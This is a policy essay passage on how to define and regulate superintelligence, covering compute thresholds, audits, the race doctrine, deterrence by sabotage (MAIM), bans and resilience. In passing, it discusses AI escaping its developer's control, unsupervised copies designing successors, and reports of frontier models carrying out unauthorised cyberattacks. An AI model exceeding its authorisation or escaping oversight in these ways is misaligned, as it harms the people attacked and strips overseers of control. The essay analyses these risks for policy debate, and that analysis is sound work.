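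The computing thresholds don't reflect the million copies, because training a model takes the same computation however many copies the company later runs. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users, but a million copies doing secret research for their developer would have no users. Yet the copies may account for most of the system's power, as they do in Amodei's "country of geniuses". A law aimed at such systems would need to limit the computing power a company uses to run its models as well as to train them, or require the company to report it.

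Outside checks are also weaker than the table may suggest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that have little in common. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

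Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June order encourages developers to give the federal government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing these models so that Congress can use it when writing laws. Until the administration publishes it, outsiders can't tell what would count as a failed review.

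### The case for a race

Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That claim makes sense only if superintelligence could decide a contest between great powers, but a week later he defined the word in a way that means every industrial country already has it.

Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". They say its supporters assume that AI will take over AI research, so the leading country will pull further ahead. Its supporters also assume that this country will use its systems to develop weapons and defences that let it disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, and that its leaders will stay in control of the systems throughout. Since no real system would be omnipotent, each assumption needs evidence.

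Supporters of the doctrine expect any lead to grow once AI improves itself, but a lead grows in relative terms only if progress accelerates. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio stays constant. If two countries both increase their effective compute tenfold each year and one is six months ahead, it has about 3.2 times as much as the other now and will have the same advantage in five years. If successive doublings instead take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a country with a six-month head start completes its fourth doubling before its rival completes its second. So the case for a decisive lead relies on at least a brief period of the accelerating growth that Thorstad doubts.

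A country with a technological lead would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Suppose its AI can locate each of a rival's twelve submarines with 95% reliability. If the detections are independent, it has only a 54% chance of finding all twelve, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attacks even if the attacker has superintelligence. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. But the paper warns that fear of a disarming attack could by itself make a country quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

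They name three dangers of a race: a rival might win it, it might cause a war, and everyone might lose control of the AI. The more powerful the system, the more the risk of losing control weakens the case for racing, because its builders couldn't make a very powerful system act against its goals. The size of the prize is therefore no reason to race unless the builders have good grounds to expect the system to share their aims.

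For example, suppose a country values controlling superintelligence at 100, a rival controlling it at 30 and nobody controlling it at 0. If both countries proceed carefully, each has an even chance of being first, and the winner keeps control 60% of the time. The expected value is 39. If the country races, its chance of being first rises to 80%, but haste cuts the chance that the winner keeps control to 40%. The expected value falls to about 34. With these probabilities, racing is the better choice only if the country values the rival's control at less than about 9, almost as low as nobody having control.

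Some supporters of racing think a rival's victory would be nearly that bad, and they may dispute the probabilities. They would add that careful work helps little if the rival rushes anyway. Rendall and colleagues answer that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so by racing, the US could provoke the competition it hopes to win. In 2024 a US congressional commission nonetheless recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

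#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, takes a similar view of the stakes but opposes such a programme. It defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which it compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs.

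Better weapons mattered, but Cortés probably could not have won with them alone. The Spanish had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if a project seems likely to give one country control of superintelligence, rival states will stop it by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. This threat should deter countries from trying to get ahead alone. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

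For MAIM to work, governments must believe that a rival's system would be overwhelming, even if not omnipotent, and must see it coming in time to act. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can and that current assessments are often inaccurate, so governments may not notice in time. Governments would also need to agree on what they were deterring. If one country sees its project as a better version of existing software and another sees it as a bid for world domination, the first may continue without expecting the attack that the second thinks it has clearly threatened. Agreeing on a definition in advance would make that mistake less likely, even if the definition were only a limit on the size of a training run.

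### The case for a ban

If no safeguard can work once a system exists, people can protect themselves only by not building it. This argument applies equally to an omnipotent system and an overwhelming one, so claiming omnipotence adds nothing to the case for a ban. Omnipotence would also make a bad legal definition, because nobody can build an omnipotent system and a law against one would prohibit nothing.

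A ban on overwhelming systems also has to take effect before one exists, when inspectors can see only weaker systems and the data centres that train them. The ban therefore needs rules for weaker systems, which is a good reason for Sanders and Casar to include precursor characteristics, even if theirs may be too broad.

Lawmakers could also act early by regulating recursive improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive improvement. An auditor could measure how much of a company's research its AI does without deciding how intelligent the AI is. Such a bill has a better chance of passing from January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses of Congress.

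A ban in a single country may only change who builds the system. If foreign developers are six months behind and don't slow down, they will reach the same point in six months. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, and his bill would instruct the government to seek such an agreement. A short delay could still be useful if researchers were close to solving a safety problem, or if the ban made other governments more willing to adopt their own.

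Countries would also have to detect violations. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and so many chips. But as algorithms improve, a forbidden system can fit in a smaller site, so an agreement that inspectors can enforce today may become unenforceable within a few years. A ban on overwhelming systems would probably gain time for safety research, stronger defences or better inspection, and its supporters need to explain how they would use that time.

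### Gradual rules and resilience

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2023), Matt O'Shaughnessy argued that policymakers should treat AI as part of a decades-long growth in the use of mathematics and data. He suggested that leaders ask whether fear of superintelligence was diverting resources from existing problems, being used to justify costly policies, or excluding people from the debate.

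His technical doubts have held up less well than these questions. He thought rising costs and a shortage of data might soon slow progress, and that people still played the central role in AI's most impressive achievements. By December 2026, the Associated Press was describing frontier models that solve complex problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The older problems he listed, such as privacy and unfair treatment by algorithms, remain.

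O'Shaughnessy complained that the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The 2026 accord covers models that companies are already training and using, but its listed concerns are security threats and unauthorised access. His question about diverted resources therefore still applies, since an audit for chemical threats doesn't help someone rejected for a job because of a faulty algorithm.

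Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the main aim of AI policy, meaning that society can prevent harm, limit it when it happens and recover afterwards. They recommend incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defences at the points an attack would target. For example, a mail server can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. These measures are useful against today's systems and don't depend on forecasts of future AI.

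They also oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved organisations. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people able to build defences. This makes a compromise difficult, since a policy that would help if superintelligence is coming soon could do harm if it isn't.

The June order shows how early access can serve resilience. Suppose a new model can find thousands of flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the stations' operators get the model 30 days before everyone else. An operator that can repair the flaws in 20 days will be safe when the model comes out, but one that needs 60 days won't be. According to Washington Technology, earlier drafts of the order set 90 days, which would have protected both. How much early access helps depends on how quickly defenders can use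 it. Early access would do little against an AI that had already left its developer's control.

If superintelligence means the endpoint of current research, rival systems, outside tests and well-defended infrastructure remain useful safeguards. How much they help depends on how fast capabilities grow as well as how powerful the system becomes. If dangerous capabilities double every two years, a law that takes three years to pass is somewhat out of date when it takes effect. If they double every four months, they grow about 500-fold in that time. Someone who expects a modest endpoint very soon may therefore reasonably want stronger rules in advance than someone who expects a more powerful one in 2060.

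Resilience can't save people from a superintelligence that is defined as overwhelming. But better defences would mean that fewer systems met that definition, so people who fear one have a reason to support resilience, even if they think it isn't enough.

### Whether a modest definition can justify a ban

Governments often restrict things that aren't certain to cause harm. A company can't sell a new medicine, for example, until it has shown that the medicine is safe enough. The Statement on Superintelligence would apply a similar rule by keeping its prohibition in place until scientists and the public are satisfied. The case for this rule depends on the possible harm being large and hard to reverse, not on a superintelligence being unstoppable.

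Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through new medical treatments, and a ban would delay those treatments by ten years. Ten million people would die as a result. About eight billion people are alive today, so the ban would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. Even a small risk from a modest system could therefore justify a ban, and anyone who also counted future generations would accept a ban for a much smaller reduction in risk.

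The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI reliably enough to base policy on it. Experts' estimates differ by far more than one in 800, so the same method could justify almost any policy. The ban would also have to reduce the risk, and it might not if it moved development into secret or to less careful countries.

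A ban based on a more modest definition would prohibit more useful AI. Banning only overwhelming systems would leave nearly all useful AI alone, while banning every system able to outperform experts at most tasks would prohibit AI research assistants that might discover new treatments. Casar, who hopes for "medical breakthroughs", would presumably want to keep those assistants. The broader ban would also be harder to enforce, because many more companies could build the systems it covered.

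Lawmakers could reduce this problem by restricting what a capable system may do. They could let the system in the test case answer biologists' questions from an isolated computer, but forbid its developer from letting a million copies design their successors without supervision. Inspectors could then check what the system can access, how many copies exist and what work they are doing, without having to settle whether its performance on 95% of cognitive tasks makes it a superintelligence.
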